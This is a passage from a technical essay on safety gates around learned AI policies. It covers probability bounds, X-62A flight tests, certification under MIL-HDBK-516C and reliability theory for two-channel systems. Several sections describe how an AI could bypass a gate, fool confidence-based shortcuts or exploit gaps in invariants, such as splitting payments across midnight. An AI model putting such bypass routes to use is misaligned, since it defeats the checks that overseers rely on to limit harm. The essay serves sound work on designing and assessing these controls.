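Here α_t is the highest chance, over all possible histories up to that point, that the set at decision t contains an unviable action. The last term, η, is the chance that the design-time argument is wrong, for example because the fallback doesn't work as its designers thought. If the argument is right and every set is sound, then at each step the system either takes a viable action or hands over to a fallback that preserves the invariants, so they hold throughout. A violation therefore requires the argument to be wrong or at least one set to be unsound, and the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. The sum has no term for the AI, so the bound stays the same even if someone replaces the AI halfway through the run.

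The gate can block unviable actions from every possible AI only if the set is sound. A sound set isn't strictly necessary for avoiding accidents, because an unviable action is one that the fallback isn't guaranteed to recover from, and it may not cause an accident.

### Side doors, confident AIs and tired clerks

The bound holds only if the AI cannot bypass the gate. If it can bypass the gate on a fraction p of occasions, the chance of a violation is at least p times the rate at which the AI chooses harmful actions when nothing stops it. Nobody can put an upper limit on that rate for an AI that doesn't exist yet, however well the current one has behaved.

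Designers can also create a bypass by accident. If a thorough check is slow, they may be tempted to skip it when the AI's confidence score is 99%. This might work well with a model whose confidence is usually justified, but a later model could output 99% for everything, and then the gate would check nothing. Wan and colleagues do allow the gate to use the AI's suggestions to *narrow* its set of actions, since removing actions from a sound set can't make it unsound.

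The fallback also has to be valid for any AI. For a braking system, this depends mostly on physics. It is less obvious when the fallback is a person. A clerk who carefully checks ten held invoices a day may approve most of three hundred without a careful check, so an agent that triggers many more refusals could make the fallback less reliable. The η that the company calculated for the old agent would then be too low, even though the gate and the clerk's instructions had not changed.

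The paper also assumes a single gate on a single path to the outside world. If an agent acts through several channels, each with its own gate, the calculation has to be redone, because one gate may have no record of what the others have let through.

### Ten thousand decisions

A gate that runs every 0.1 s makes 10,000 decisions in under 17 minutes, so even small error rates add up quickly.

| Chance of an unsound set at each decision | Bound for 10,000 decisions, leaving out η | Actual chance if the errors are independent |
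|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 1.0% |

An error rate of one in 10,000 provides no guarantee, even over a short drive. Few sensors could support a claimed rate of one in a million.

Wan and colleagues suggest a different way of accounting. The engineers build an estimator that gives a range of possible states at each moment, with a guarantee for the whole trip: the chance that the true state *ever* falls outside the range is at most Γ. The gate then approves only actions that are viable in every state within the range. The bound becomes

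P(an invariant is ever broken) ≤ Γ + ε₁ + … + ε_T + η,

where ε_t is the chance that the gate makes a mistake in working out its set at decision t. If the gate uses a fixed calculation, with no random sampling, and engineers have shown that the calculation is right, every ε_t is zero. With Γ at 0.5% and η at 0.1%, the bound is 0.6% for the trip, however many decisions it contains. The designer pays for this with wider ranges, which make the gate refuse more.

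Wan and colleagues list some common mistakes. If a system tracks 13 quantities and each has a 95% range, the chance that all 13 ranges are right may be only 51%. A subtler mistake is to measure the estimator's error rate with only one AI in control, because Γ has to hold for every AI. If engineers test a position estimator on recordings of a cautious driving policy, and the policy's replacement corners harder or takes a route through tunnels, the estimator may be wrong far more often. This condition seems the most likely to fail unnoticed, because the engineers have not changed the gate.

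### When the gate can't tell wet from dry

Suppose the vehicle can brake at 4 m/s² on a dry road but only 2 m/s² on a wet one. It is 26.5 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, and the AI proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² until the next check. Including the distance covered while accelerating, the vehicle would need 14.0 m to stop on a dry road and 27.0 m on a wet one. The proposal is therefore viable only if the road is dry, and the gate's decision depends on whether its sensors can distinguish a dry road from a wet one.

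The second theorem sets a limit on how well any gate can do in this position:

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

Here α is the chance that the gate approves an unviable action when the road is wet, and β is the chance that it refuses this safe acceleration when the road is dry. δ measures how much the gate's data differ between the two roads. It is the largest difference between an event's probability on a dry road and its probability on a wet one, taken over all events in the data. It is 0 when the data have the same distribution on both roads and 1 when the gate can always tell the roads apart.

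The gate approves the acceleration on a wet road at most a fraction α of the time. Approval depends only on the gate's data and perhaps its own random choices, so the probability of approval can be at most δ higher on a dry road. The gate therefore approves the acceleration on a dry road at most α + δ of the time and refuses it the rest of the time.

With δ = 0.2 and α = 0.01, the gate can approve the safe acceleration at most 21% of the time, no matter how good the algorithm or the AI is.

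Designers can still rule out one of the possibilities, for instance by using the vehicle only in a warehouse whose floor they can show will stay dry. They can also have the gate approve only actions that are safe on both wet and dry roads. Holding a steady speed needs 26.0 m on a wet road, so the gate can allow it with 26.5 m available, whether the road is wet or dry. If no action is safe on both, the gate hands over to the fallback, which must also work on a wet road, where immediate braking takes 25 m.

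Better sensors also help because they increase δ, and more readings or a brief test of the brakes can do the same. Wan and colleagues show that, for one standard type of sensor model, their upper limit on δ grows only with the square root of the number of readings. Waiting for more data is pointless if nothing the vehicle can do would make the two roads produce different readings. A designer might also accept a larger α, but this should be an explicit decision about risk, and the theorem shows what the benefit would be.

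### AI pilots behind safety limits from the 1990s

The best-known practical test of the guarantee is the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has heavily modified for research. Learned policies have flown it since December 2022. According to The Air Current, its gate is a system of "safety trips" that dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. The school installed new computers in 2022 to run learned models but left the safety trips unchanged. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called that decision "hugely important" because the new pilots were "completely unproven robots".

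AI agents from two research programmes flew the first campaign of 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* describes engineers replacing one programme's algorithms with the other's in minutes. An official from one of the programmes said the team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours, and credited this to the design of the safety trips. In September 2023, the aircraft flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that by then the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights.

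Repeating a conventional safety analysis after each of those changes would have taken far longer than the programme lasted, so the flights show that a fixed gate lets a team change the AI quickly. They are weaker evidence about how reliable the gate is. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, but does not say how often the automatic trips did, which would be more informative. The number of flights is also very small. Even if the chance of an accident were 13% per flight, a team would complete 21 flights without one about one time in twenty.

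The team also treated the choice of AI as relevant to safety. In early simulations, the AI had no rules against overloading the airframe. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the developers added such rules before the live flights, and that agents flew only after simulations showed them to be routinely safe. In *Autonomy for the World*, Shield AI, one of the developers, describes testing first in simulation, then with the real aircraft hardware, and then in supervised flight. The fallback was a trained test pilot in the cockpit, which other operators of AI-controlled aircraft may not have.

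A later experiment on the same aircraft came closer to a guarantee against *any* policy. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, fitted it with a filter based on barrier functions. The filter continuously predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. As the aircraft nears a limit, the filter mixes more of that manoeuvre into the pilot's commands, up to complete control. Human pilots flew 14 test scenarios over five flights, and in some of them deliberately tried to break the limits on g-force, altitude and position. The filter kept the aircraft within every limit. A skilled pilot trying to cross a boundary is a harder test than an AI that might cross it by accident, but 14 scenarios can't cover every possible policy, and the limits were simple ones that the aircraft's own instruments could measure.

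Changing the AI has since become routine on the X-62A. In the autumn of 2025, students at the school flew at least five missile-evasion agents over about half a dozen flights. According to Aerospace America, the crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet and pressed "go". They took back the controls when the agent had dodged the simulated missile, been hit or exceeded the safety parameters. In April 2026 the aircraft carried a third-party developer's agent and new safety rules meant to enforce limits chosen by the user, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live target over eight flights. In July, DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced that AI agents now also fly F-16s converted from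 the ordinary fleet.

### Certifying a neural controller behind a filter

A test flight with a safety pilot needs much less paperwork than an aircraft in service. In April 2024 the school's commandant said that there was no route to certifying an aircraft flown by machine learning (Breaking Defense, *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, 2024). Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues had already sketched part of such a route in *Bridging the Gap* (2023), where they asked whether a neural network behind a filter could meet the US military's airworthiness criteria, set out in the handbook MIL-HDBK-516C.

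The handbook assumes an argument of the form

C and V, therefore P.

If engineers have verified the controller (C) and the vehicle (V), the aircraft has the safety properties it needs (P). For a neural network, nobody can verify C in full. With a filter, the argument becomes

C′ and R and V′, therefore P,

where R stands for the properties of the filter, and C′ and V′ are shorter lists of things to verify about the controller and the vehicle. C′ is shorter than C, but it is still there. In this version the AI has not left the safety argument altogether.

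Rowanhill and colleagues went through two sections of the handbook and found two criteria that engineers could not practically meet for a neural network by the usual methods. One requires engineers to show that the software does not contribute to hazards, and the other requires a plan for verifying every function. For both, they propose arguing that every command passes through the filter and that the filter issues only commands that satisfy the safety constraints. This argument requires 51 pieces of evidence, including 11 proofs or other mathematical analyses.

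Much of this evidence should remain valid when the AI changes. For example, to show that the barrier functions are correct, engineers must supply models of how the aircraft moves, limits on outside disturbances, figures for control delays and an analysis of corner cases. Retraining the network changes none of these, but mounting a heavy pod under the wing might change several. For this kind of aircraft, a change of equipment could therefore require more re-certification than a change of AI.

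The argument only partly meets the criterion on hazards, because it covers only the hazards that the filter's constraints exclude. If no constraint excludes a hazard, the engineers still have to verify the network. Rowanhill and colleagues also left other important sections of the handbook for later and worked with an abstract design, so they offer a template that an airworthiness authority could accept or reject.

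### What a new policy still changes

Even when every condition holds, the guarantee covers only the invariants. Wan and colleagues state that the AI still determines how often the gate refuses and how well the system does its job, and both can change a great deal with a new policy.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports an extreme case of a gate overriding a learned policy. Its policies learn both what to do and how long to wait before acting again. When the researchers fixed the waiting time and let a policy learn only the action, the gate overrode it on 80.6% of steps in a pendulum-balancing task. If a company replaced its model and got this result, its system would be safe, but the fallback would be making most of the decisions.

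Retraining can have this sort of effect even if the method stays the same. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), researchers used a gate while training simulated spacecraft to dock, repeating each training method with ten random seeds. Policies trained with one method docked successfully 92% of the time with the gate on and 34% with it off. Results varied widely between seeds, and the researchers concluded that chance partly determines whether a policy comes to depend on the gate. Two versions of a policy that score the same with the gate on may therefore depend on it to very different degrees.

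Developers can reduce the load by training the AI with the gate in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained this way can eventually perform as well as one designed around the safety constraints, even if nobody tells it that the gate exists. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robot policies trained with a gate learned to avoid unnecessary overrides. Both methods use the same gate in training and in service, so the AI may perform worse if developers later change the gate. The gate itself remains valid if they replace the AI.

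A policy that learned without the gate may also be unprepared for the gate's interventions. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes this problem in robots that learn from human demonstrations. When a filter changes a robot's action, the robot can end up in a position that no demonstration covered. It may then choose badly, which makes another intervention more likely. The paper's remedy is to collect more varied demonstrations, so that the robot knows how to continue from wherever the filter leaves it.

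A new policy can also reach gaps in the rules that the old one never approached. To turn left, one of the missile-evasion agents on the X-62A banked right and pushed the stick forward, where a human pilot would bank left and pull back. The crew floated out of their seats through a wide outside turn that ended in a dive. The manoeuvre did no harm, but the crew had not expected it, and the only protection against such surprises is a limit that someone has already thought to write.

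The invoice agent has a gap of this kind. Its third invariant keeps *the day's* payments under £50,000, so an agent that works office hours can never pay out more than that in one night. Suppose its replacement runs around the clock and clears a backlog at midnight, paying £49,000 at 11.58 p.m. and another £49,000 at 12.02 a.m. The gate correctly approves both, and every theorem above still holds, but £98,000 has left the company in four minutes. The company meant to limit how much it could lose before somebody noticed, and a daily total happened to do that with the old agent. It would be sensible to run a new model for a while without letting it pay anybody, and to look at the payments the gate would have approved as well as those it would have refused.

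## How much reliability does an independent check add?

Engineers rate a protective component by its *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen occasion when the system needs it. Each such occasion is a demand. Suppose the company adds a fraud detector to its payment system, so that every fraudulent invoice is a demand. The agent misses one fraudulent invoice in a thousand, and the detector also misses one in a thousand. The company can multiply the two figures, and conclude that both will miss only one in a million, only if the two failures are statistically independent.

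Multiplying the two failure probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that one component's failure does not change how likely the other is to fail. If both miss the same fraudulent invoices, the company will still pay one fraudulent invoice in a thousand, and the detector will add nothing. We can't tell from the two probabilities alone which case applies.

### Multiplying layers in the chemical industry

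Chemical engineers routinely multiply probabilities in this way. In *layers of protection analysis* (LOPA), a method the industry developed in the 1990s, they estimate how often a dangerous event begins, multiply by the failure probability of each layer of protection, and compare the result with a target. Suppose a fuel tank begins to overfill once in ten years, the high-level alarm and its operator fail to stop it one time in ten, and an automatic shut-off fails one time in a hundred. The tank should then overflow 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

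Now suppose the operator and the shut-off both stop the flow by closing the same valve, and a stuck valve causes half of the shut-off's failures. A stuck valve makes both layers fail together, so the tank overflows about once in 1,800 years.

Real analyses have contained mistakes of this kind. In December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London and the vapour exploded. Similar depots later sent LOPA studies to the regulator, and Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) examined seven of them in detail in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*. Some analysts had split the event that starts an overfill into several components and assumed these were independent, which could have made the event look unrealistically rare. After reviewing a later round of studies, Chambers and Pearson (2011) warned in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*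 that if a tank's ordinary alarm layer and its supposedly independent layer share a valve, the valve's failure would disable both. They added that two layers may also rely on the same operator.

The individual figures were often weak too. Some studies used an operator error rate of one in a thousand, which the regulator's specialists considered very low to use without strong evidence. One engineer did not know where the company's error probabilities had come from, only that the company had always used them. Chambers and Pearson point out that two databases may agree only because one copied the other.

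### Hard cases

An engineer can find a shared valve on a drawing, but multiplication can be just as misleading when the components share no parts. Suppose 1% of fraudulent invoices are skilful forgeries. The agent misses a tenth of these, the detector misses a tenth of these, and neither misses anything else. Each has a failure probability of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, as before. Even if their mistakes on the skilful forgeries are unrelated, the chance that both fail is

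0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

which is a hundred times the product of their failure probabilities. If the agent has missed an invoice, the invoice must be a skilful forgery, so the detector's chance of missing it is one in ten.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, turned this observation into a general theory. They imagined all the programs that different teams might write for the same task. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of those programs that would fail on it, which later writers call its difficulty. Two teams that work separately amount to two random draws from this population. On any particular input, their programs fail together with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs gives

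P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average and Var the variance, a measure of how much difficulty varies between inputs. The first term is the tempting product. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult, apart from any that never occur, so in practice the product is too optimistic. For the forgeries, the first term is 0.000001 and the variance is 0.000099.

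The second program may add very little. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058. If two programs failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.000034. The correct figure is 0.0037, so adding the second program prevents only about a third of the failures.

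Two teams that use different methods may find different inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to this case:

P(A and B both fail) = P(A) × P(B) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

P(A) and P(B) are the average failure probabilities of programs written by each method. The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. If it is negative, the probability that both programs fail on the same input is lower than P(A)P(B). The designer of a gate would like a negative covariance, but Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming one for a real system. Measuring θ would require commissioning many separate versions of each program and running them all on the same inputs.

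How often the check fails matters as well as how different it is from the policy. A check that tends to fail on different inputs from the policy may still prevent fewer accidents than one that is more similar to the policy but fails less often.

### Knowing where only one component fails

Engineers can bound the covariance if they know how often the gate fails on each type of demand, even if they have only an average figure for the policy. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of ‘difficulty’ variation on the probability of coincident failure*, studied a reactor protection system in which one channel contained software and the other was purely hardware. There were fewer than 20 types of demand, and engineers could estimate how often the hardware failed on each, but they had only one overall figure for the software. Bishop and colleagues found the worst case by assuming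 that the software fails only on the types of demand that the hardware handles worst.

The same calculation works for a braking gate. Suppose the gate fails on 0.1% of demands in clear weather and 2% in fog, and that 5% of demands occur in fog. Its average failure probability is about 0.002. If the driving policy's average failure probability is 0.001, the product is 0.000002. But if the policy fails only in fog, the chance that both fail is 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002, ten times as high. This is the highest possible value if the two fail independently within each type of weather. Under the same assumption, if the gate were equally reliable in all weather, the two would fail independently overall, regardless of the weather in which the policy failed.

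Averages also leave out part of a check's value. Littlewood and colleagues describe a hypothetical project in which a second version only halves the average failure probability, from 0.001 to 0.0005, but lowers the upper bound that the developers could promise with 99% confidence from 0.01 to 0.001. The second version mostly protects against the project having produced an unusually bad program. That is a good reason to add a gate to a learned policy, since retraining by the same method can give very different results, as it did for the simulated spacecraft.

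### Sizewell B and the possibly perfect check

In the early 1990s Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, helped assess the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The protection system has two parts, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it tests its own hardware and manages its own backups. The secondary system does much less and uses hard-wired circuits that do not depend on software.

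Nobody could plausibly claim that 100,000 lines of code contained no mistakes. The original requirement allowed the primary system to fail on at most one demand in 10,000, although the regulator later accepted one in 1,000. Engineers can test claims of this size. According to Littlewood and colleagues, they need about 4,600 consecutive demands without a failure for 99% confidence in one in 1,000, and 46,000 for one in 10,000. At the same rate, one in a million would take 4.6 million. Combining a modest claim about the primary system with a separate claim about the secondary one would require much less testing, but the covariance prevents engineers from simply multiplying the two failure probabilities.

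Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex system, A, and a simple one, B. They avoid the covariance by changing the claim about B. They ask how likely B is to contain a fault that could ever cause a critical failure, rather than how often B fails. If B contains no such fault, they call it perfect, even if it departs from its detailed specification in ways that don't affect safety.

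The pair fails only if A and B both fail. A perfect B never fails, so

P(pair fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

The multiplication is valid this time because whether B has a fault does not depend on the demand. A's failure on a demand does not change whether B has a fault, although it means the demand was probably hard, and a faulty B is more likely to fail on a hard demand. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) compares this to drawing a ball from each of two urns. In the first urn, each ball is a possible demand, and it is black if A fails on that demand. In the second, each ball is a program that B's developers might have written, and it is black if that program has a fault. The colour of the ball drawn from one urn does not affect the colour of the ball drawn from the other.

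Littlewood and Rushby achieve this simplicity by conservatively assuming that an imperfect B fails every time A does, however rare its fault may be. Difficulty then cannot worsen the result, because the calculation already assumes the greatest possible overlap between A's and B's failures.

The argument suits the company's original payment gate, which does two look-ups and an addition, but it does not show that the learned fraud detector adds any reliability. The detector is known to make mistakes, so the probability that it is imperfect is 1, and the bound equals the agent's own failure probability. The detector may still catch most fraud, but the company would have to show this by testing the agent and the detector together.

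### Doubts that affect both components

So far the two probabilities have been known numbers. In practice an assessor has to estimate them, and the estimates may be linked. If A fails during testing, the assessor may suspect that A's developers misunderstood the requirements, and may then trust B less as well.

Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the requirements were unclear. If they were clear, P(A fails) is 0.0001 and P(B is imperfect) is 0.001. If they were unclear, both are a hundred times higher. The assessor should multiply the two probabilities within each case and then average the results, which gives 0.0001. Averaging first gives about 0.0011 for A and 0.011 for B, and their product is 0.000012, less than an eighth of the correct figure. Nearly all the risk comes from the case in which unclear requirements made both components worse.

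Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C for everything that could affect both components, such as a shared sensor or a misread requirement. They assume that any such problem makes A certain to fail and B certain to be imperfect. Writing P(A) for the probability that A fails and P(B) for the probability that B is imperfect, the bound becomes

P(pair fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(A) × P(B),

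or, since C is small, C + P(A)P(B).

Littlewood and Rushby suggest 0.00001 (one in 100,000) for C. British assessors commonly refuse to accept a claim below about 0.0001 or 0.00001 for any system, however good the evidence, and guidance for British civil nuclear plants recommends a limit of 0.00001 for common-cause failures. Littlewood and Rushby think the chance of a shared fault could be as low as one in ten million for a well-designed pair, but they use 0.00001 because C also has to cover the link between the assessor's estimates.

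| P(A) | P(B) | C | Bound on the pair's failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.0000101 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00011 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001001 |

With the values in the top row, which Littlewood and Rushby consider plausible and cautious, adding B reduces the failure probability at least fiftyfold, from 0.001 to at most 0.00002. Making B a hundred times less likely to be imperfect only halves that bound. If C is 0.0001, the same improvement to B reduces the bound by 9%. A team in this position would gain more from looking for what the gate and the policy have in common than from improving the gate further.

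Reliability engineers have an older way of allowing for shared failures, the *beta factor*. For two identical components, β is the fraction of each one's failures that come from a cause affecting both. If each fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + (1 − β)²p².

With p = 0.001 and β = 1%, this is 0.000011, nearly all of it from the first term, βp. That term has the same role as C, so a β of 1% corresponds to a C of 0.00001. The skilful forgeries correspond to a β of about 10%.

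The beta factor is convenient for duplicate pumps or sensors because engineers can estimate it from records of similar equipment, but it fits a policy and a gate less well. It takes shared failures as a fixed fraction of all failures, so halving p also halves the estimate of shared failures. Yet better training can halve the policy's failures without removing those caused by a requirement that both teams misread. It is also unclear whether β should be a fraction of the policy's failures or the gate's when the policy fails a thousand times as often. C avoids both problems, but there are seldom records from which to estimate it.

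### Continuous monitoring and false alarms

A reactor protection system may go months without a demand, whereas the gate on a vehicle or a payment agent works all the time. For systems like these, Littlewood and Rushby use rates per hour:

rate of missed violations ≤ M₁ + F_A × P(B₁).

F_A is the rate at which the policy tries to break an invariant. P(B₁) is the probability that the gate has a fault that could make it miss a violation, and M₁ is the rate of misses caused by anything that the two share. A gate can also refuse safe actions, which needs a separate calculation:

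rate of false alarms ≤ M₂ + F_B × P(B₂).

Here P(B₂) is the probability that the gate has a fault that causes false alarms, F_B is how often it would raise them if it did, and M₂ again covers shared mechanisms. The bound does not include F_A, so it does not depend on how good the policy is.

Suppose the payment agent proposes one forbidden payment every 100 hours, and each one that goes through costs the company £5,000 on average. Without a gate, the company loses £50 an hour. If P(B₁) is 0.001 and M₁ is one in a million hours, the gate reduces this loss to about 5p an hour. Suppose also that a gate with the other kind of fault would wrongly refuse one payment an hour, and that each refusal costs £20 in clerk time. If P(B₂) is 0.01 and M₂ is 0.001, false alarms cost up to 22p an hour, four times as much as the violations that still get through.

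When a false alarm is itself dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby estimate that P(B₂) might have to be as low as one in a million. If testing shows that even a faulty gate would rarely raise a false alarm, one in a thousand may be enough.

These formulas cover only mistakes in carrying out the rule. A gate that refuses an honest supplier's new bank account is following its rule, so it still counts as perfect even though it has raised a false alarm. Because a rule matches the real danger better in some cases than in others, Littlewood and Rushby say that engineers should estimate the rule's reliability separately from the claim of perfection. They add that there is little point in a near-perfect monitor for a poor rule, and two airliner incidents in their paper support this.

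Aircraft designers already take advantage of the difference between the two components. Industry guidelines grade development work by rigour, with Level A the highest. They suggest that a Level A system can combine a main channel developed to Level C with a monitor developed to Level A.

### Can anyone estimate the chance of perfection?

Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody has experience of estimating P(B). They think values from 0.01 to 0.0001 are credible for a simple program with a machine-checked proof, and they chose the most cautious of these for their example. Some doubt always remains about whether the developers correctly wrote down the properties that the proof needs to cover. A single failure in the final tests invalidates the claim, and the developers must then replace the whole channel.

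A long run of successful tests may add little confidence that a program is perfect, because a program with a one-in-a-billion fault would pass a million tests almost as reliably as a perfect one. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor starts out confident that B has at least a 22% chance of being perfect. After 1,000 successful tests, the assessor can safely conclude only that the chance of a fault is below 76.5%. That bound falls to 76.0% after 100,000 tests and is still 76.0% after ten million.

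Zhao and colleagues therefore replace perfection with *quasi-perfection*, which means a failure probability no higher than some very small number ε. A reactor protection system that faces two demands a year for 50 years will meet about 100. If ε is 0.0001, a quasi-perfect system has a 99% chance of handling all of them, which for practical purposes is as good as perfection. The bound becomes

P(pair fails) ≤ ε × (1 − P(B)) + P(A) × P(B),

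where P(B) is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. With ε at one in a million, the same assessor's figure falls to 74.1% after 100,000 tests and to 0.014% after ten million. Ten million tests are out of the question for most physical equipment. A computer could run that many on the payment gate in an afternoon, although they would count as evidence only if the test cases occurred in the same proportions as in real use.

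Littlewood and Rushby quote a rule from later work for combining uncertain estimates, which is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that P(A) is below 0.0001, and 90% confident that P(B) is below 0.0001, can be 85% confident that the pair's failure probability is below one in 100 million, even if the estimates are linked. But the assessor has set no limit on the failure probability for the other 15%, in which the pair might fail every time.

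In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an assessor is 95% confident that P(A) is below 0.00001 and 95% confident that P(B) is below 0.01. The pair's average failure probability could still be 0.05, because the assessor has not ruled out complete failure in the remaining 5%. If the assessor is also certain that P(A) is no worse than 0.001 and P(B) no worse than 0.1, the highest possible average drops to about 0.000005. Adding these two certain limits improves the result ten-thousandfold, so they deserve at least as much scrutiny as the 95% confidence limits.

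A reviewer of that paper doubted that assessors who could be legally responsible for a mistake would be more willing to supply a few such numbers than a complete probability distribution. Zhao and colleagues reply that their method makes the task considerably easier, and that an assessor who cannot supply even these numbers should not make the claim. This seems fair, but it means the method may leave some useful systems without a reliability estimate.

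All these results are upper bounds, and the true failure probability may be far lower. For example, a faulty B might still catch most of A's failures, and a misread requirement might matter only once a year. The bounds are good evidence that a system is safe enough, but a poor way to choose between two designs, since the one with the higher bound may be safer. Zhao and colleagues also reject a shortcut they have seen in practice. Engineers multiply two ordinary failure probabilities and argue that each figure is pessimistic enough to make up for any dependence, but nobody knows how much pessimism would be enough.

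### When the policy's situations change

The inputs to these formulas change in different ways when a learned policy meets new situations. P(A) depends directly on which situations occur. Littlewood and colleagues stress that a program has a reliability only in a particular environment, and that tests in one environment cannot predict its reliability in another. If skilful forgeries rise from 1% to 5% of fraudulent invoices, the failure probabilities of the agent and the detector each rise from 0.001 to 0.005. The probability that both fail rises from 0.0001 to 0.0005, even though neither component has changed.

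Retraining causes a similar problem. The cautious approach is to treat a program as new after any change and count only the tests it has passed since. A company that updates its agent every month would then have to test it each time on another 4,600 fraudulent invoices, chosen to match what fraudsters will send next month, and the agent would have to make no mistakes.

P(B) is much more stable, because a gate with no faults has none in any mixture of situations that stays within the conditions its developers assumed. A company that cannot defend any figure for its next agent can set P(A) to 1, which leaves a bound of C + P(B). With P(B) at 0.01, that is about 0.01, some 500 times worse than the earlier bound of 0.00002. A company that knows less about its policy should therefore spend more on verifying the gate, since reducing P(B) a hundredfold, which only halved the earlier bound, lowers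 this one to 0.00011.

C is the hardest input to justify. Tests won't reveal a misread requirement if the people who wrote the tests misread it too. A change in use can also make a harmless shared assumption dangerous, for example when the policy and the gate both assume the braking rate of a dry road. Fraud makes C even harder to estimate, because fraudsters do not choose their invoices at random. Once one of them finds a trick that works on both the agent and the gate, others will repeat it, and Littlewood and Rushby's assumption that a shared fault always causes a failure becomes realistic. Setting C to 0.00001 for the payment system means assuming there is only a 1 in 100,000 chance that such a trick exists.

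## Do separately written programs and checks fail separately?

If enough people write the same program, researchers can count how often two versions fail on the same input. Several groups have done this since the late 1970s to test *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write a program from one specification, the system runs every version, and a voter takes the majority answer.

Some early systems used only two versions. The Airbus A310 compared two programs that controlled its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if they disagreed. On the railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red if two programs gave different results. This design is close to a policy with a gate, except that the second program repeats the whole job, while a gate tests a few conditions.

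### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, write programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read up to 100 points from a simulated radar, test them against 15 geometric conditions, such as whether some of the points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any book they liked but could not discuss the project with each other.

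Each student's program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all the programs. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already passed through several million tests. Each program produced 241 results per input, and any wrong result counted as a failure. Since each input represented an unusual event on the radar, Knight and Leveson estimated that a million inputs corresponded to about twenty years of use.

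The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on 702 of the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have been expected to fail on about 127 inputs. Two or more actually failed on 1,255, and on two of those, eight programs failed.

Some pairs of programs shared far more failures than the total suggests. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and one of the California programs failed on all of them. The California program looked like a good check because it failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall. At that rate, if the two had failed independently, they would probably have shared no failures.

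Averaged over all 351 pairs, two programs failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, a rate 54 times lower than that of one program alone. Multiplying the two programs' failure rates, as if they failed independently, gives an average of only 0.36 in a million, which underestimates the joint failures by a factor of 36.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs, and most of these shared faults were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds. When testing whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student checked for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. The students gave similar answers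 when asked which parts of the task had been hardest, as expected under the difficulty model. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in others.

### The dispute with Avizienis

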